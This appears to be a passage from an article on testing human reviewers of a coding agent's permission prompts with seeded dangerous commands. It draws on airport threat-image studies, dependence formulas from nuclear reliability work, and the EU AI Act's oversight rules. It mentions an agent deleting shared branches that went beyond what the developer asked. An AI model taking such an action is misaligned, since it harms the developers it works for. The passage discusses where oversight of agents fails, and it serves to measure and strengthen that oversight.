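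Even after 20 catches out of 20, a team can be 95% confident only that the catch rate is at least 86%. Showing that it is at least 95% would take 59 catches in a row. For a catch rate near 60%, a confidence interval of ten points either side takes about 90 seeds, and one of five points either side takes about 370. A team would need nearly 400 seeds early in a session and as many late in the session to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%.

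If one prompt in every hundred is a seed, a developer who answers 40 prompts each morning would take 50 mornings to see 20 seeds. Most teams will therefore have to pool results from several reviewers, and the pooled result will describe the step as a whole, not any one person. The seeds also need to vary, because if all 20 are the same command, the interval applies only to that command.

### Fake threats at airports

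Airports have run seeded tests on a large scale for years. Their system, threat image projection, inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag image again with the fake item removed.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of these tests at a European airport. The data included 1,199,838 responses from 728 screeners, who knew that the system was monitoring them. About 2.9% of the images contained a fake threat.

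The researchers first asked how many fake threats it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Reliability here is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This formula fitted the airport's data well. When the average screener caught less than 90% of the fakes, about 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which the researchers consider enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, which took an average of 214 fakes. If reviewers of prompts differed as much as these screeners did, a score based on 20 seeds would have a reliability of only about 0.3. Most of the differences between individual scores would be due to luck, so a manager shouldn't discipline anyone over them.

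As the airport's average catch rate rose, it became harder to tell screeners apart by their catch rates, and by the last half-year it took 189 fake images to do so with a reliability of 0.7. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year.

Screeners who caught more of the fakes were also better at catching real items. In roughly 1,200 covert tests at the airport, people tried to carry actual prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of them. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the fakes was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so a screener who catches 90% of the fakes would not necessarily catch 90% of real bombs.

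Nobody can calculate a false alarm rate from the airport's data, because the system recorded only the total number of bags rejected. Many of those were correctly rejected for containing a forbidden bottle of water. Without a false alarm rate, nobody can say whether a screener with a high score is good at spotting prohibited items or simply rejects a lot of bags.

Seeds can also measure the effect of time on task. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a field study in which 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a stretch instead of the 20 minutes that European rules allow. Their catch rate fell over the session only when many bags were arriving, as they sped up to cope. The paper also cites an earlier airport study in which screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of the fakes at first and 87% after half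 an hour. These results suggest analysing seeds by how fast prompts arrive as well as by time on task.

### How seeds change what they measure

Airports insert fake threats partly to counter the low-prevalence effect, by keeping targets from being rare. But the fake threats also make screeners more alert, so the test doesn't measure how alert they would be without it.

The earlier formula gives the size of this effect for an ideal reviewer who has a d′ of 2 and works behind the filter that leaves one dangerous prompt in a thousand. The table applies if she can't tell seeds from real dangers and treats missing either as 100 times as bad as a false rejection.

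| Seeds | Seeds and real dangers among prompts | Best catch rate | Best false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 200 prompts | 0.6% | 77% | 11% |
| 3 in 100 prompts | 3.1% | 94% | 34% |

At the airport's rate of about three in a hundred, she would refuse a third of all harmless actions. Even one seed in 200 would lead to about three more real catches and 890 extra false rejections per 10,000 prompts. If one real catch justifies 100 false rejections, those catches justify only about 330. Real people adjust less than the formula requires, so the actual effect should be smaller. But a team that measures 77% with seeds can't claim 77% after it stops using them. The first seed each reviewer sees is the best guide to how the step works without seeds, provided nobody has announced the test.

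Experiments confirm that extra targets change people's criterion. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, volunteers searched noisy images for a faint letter or blob. Adding images that always contained a target raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. The volunteers became readier to report a target, but there was no convincing evidence that they became better at telling targets from other things. With the more realistic blobs, false alarms rose along with hits.

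Targets can also come in bursts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies for missed rare targets. The only one that worked was short runs in which half the images contained a target and people learned whether they were right, and it too increased false alarms. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tried bursts on working screeners, who found more threats during the burst and for a time afterwards, as Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports. In that study, people also got better at telling threats from harmless items. The benefit generally fades within a few dozen images, so a burst on Monday morning won't help people review Friday's prompts.

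Extra targets help only if they resemble the real ones. In one experiment, showing a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Seeded prompts about deleted files may likewise do little to help a reviewer notice a leaked password, so a team should seed each important type of danger and report a separate catch rate for each.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned the result of every search, because nearly every result confirmed that there was nothing to find. Feedback after seeds alone has the opposite effect because it makes dangers seem common. A reviewer who approves a seed should learn of it soon afterwards if the purpose is training, but at the end of the session if the purpose is a clean measurement.

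### Recognisable tests and consent

A seed measures attention to danger only if reviewers don't recognise it as a test. Some of the fake threats used in airport screening look wrong because the system inserts them into X-ray images without regard to what is in the bag. A bomb might pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate a sample of these images, and 24% contained such flaws.

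The same team then measured how much the flaws help screeners find threats. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), 83 professional screeners searched 600 of the images. Some saw each image with the fake threat and others saw it without. Odd angles made threats easier to find, but impossible positions did not, perhaps because people notice those only after they have spotted the item. Without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have been about 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

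Fakes that landed in nearly empty trays caused a larger distortion. When the researchers left out the simplest images, the catch rate was about ten points lower. A terrorist would presumably hide a bomb in a cluttered bag. Seeded command prompts could inflate the catch rate in the same way if they are realistic but too easy.

A seed for a coding agent can be easy to spot if it mentions a folder the agent has never touched. A reviewer can then do well on the test just by learning to refuse commands that don't fit the task. That habit is useful, but it wouldn't have saved the shared branches, because deleting them seemed to fit the request to clean up. Seeds should therefore include actions that follow naturally from the developer's instructions but go slightly beyond what the developer wanted.

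Reviewers may also learn to treat tests as the only danger. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that no fake is present. They recommend frequent covert tests as well. The equivalent for an agent is to have it issue a dangerous command in a disposable copy of the project, where the reviewer sees a real action and the history that led to it.

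Secret tests raise the question of consent. In the mammogram-like experiments, the researchers told the volunteers about the added targets because they did not think a clinic could deceive its radiologists. The screeners in the 2023 field study gave informed consent, and the aviation authority required the researchers to stop if detection fell to an unsafe level. An employer can tell reviewers that tests occur and what happens to the scores, without saying when the tests will come. This will probably make reviewers more careful for a while and bias the first results upward. That bias is worth accepting because people who discover a secret test may focus on finding the next one.

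### How much credit a safety case can give

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It often involves multiplying failure rates. If the filter misses 10% of dangers and the reviewer misses 40%, as in the example with 20 seeds, together they miss 4% only if their failures are independent.

Nuclear engineers have long had a rough correction for this. Swain and Guttmann (1983), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, defined five levels of dependence between one task and the next. If N is the probability of failing the second task when it is independent of the first, the formulas below give the probability of failing it after failing the first. The last two columns apply them to this example.

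| Dependence | Formula | Reviewer misses, if N = 40% | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 40% | 4.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 43% | 4.3% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 49% | 4.9% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 70% | 7.0% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10.0% |

The formulas matter most when the reviewer seems excellent. However small N is, the reviewer still misses at least 5% of what got past the filter if dependence is low. That minimum rises to about 14% under moderate dependence and 50% under high dependence. An analyst who assumes high dependence therefore cannot claim that the reviewer removes more than half of the remaining risk.

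The handbook's dependence levels describe people doing related tasks, so applying them to software followed by a person is an analogy. An analyst also has to choose among the levels by judgement. In Anthropic's test, the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands overall and 95% of those the classifier missed, close to the 93% that high dependence would give. But if all the seeds are dangers that the filter really missed, the reviewer's miss rate already includes this overlap, and applying a formula as well would count it twice.

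The chemical industry limits how much protection a plant can claim from a human operator. In layer of protection analysis, a standard method for adding up a plant's safeguards, analysts usually assume that a trained operator's response to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten. They can use a rate as low as one in ten only if the alarm is clear, the operator has enough time to act, and the response is independent of whatever caused the problem. EEMUA's alarm guidance advises against claiming a failure rate below one in a hundred for any operator action, however simple.

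These limits concern operators who respond to an alarm. A prompt behind a blocking filter raises no alarm, so a designer shouldn't assume the tenfold reduction in risk. The reviewers caught 12 out of 20, which suggests that they cut the remaining risk by a factor of 2.5. At the lower end of the interval, where they catch 39%, the factor is 1.6. A cautious team would use 1.6 in its safety case until it has more data, and would stop using it if the prompts, reviewers or filter changed.

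### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act doesn't require the first person's verdict to be hidden from the second.

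These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An ordinary coding agent is not on the list, so Article 14 will not apply to most permission prompts.

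The review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that people can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. The legal scholar Ben Green raised a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. He argued that they rely on people to judge an algorithm's output and decide when to override it, which people generally do poorly. The policies can then do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, and the person overseeing it takes the blame for its mistakes.

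Green's evidence mostly concerns officials who use predictions about people, for instance in courts, and it doesn't show that removing the person would be better. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 seeds still stops some errors. Green's argument applies most strongly when an organisation accepts a weaker filter because a person will check its output, but hasn't measured what that person catches. He proposed requiring public agencies to provide evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

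Seeded tests could supply that evidence, but Article 14 doesn't expressly require them. European aviation rules go further and require more training for any screener whose catch rate on projected threats falls below a set threshold.
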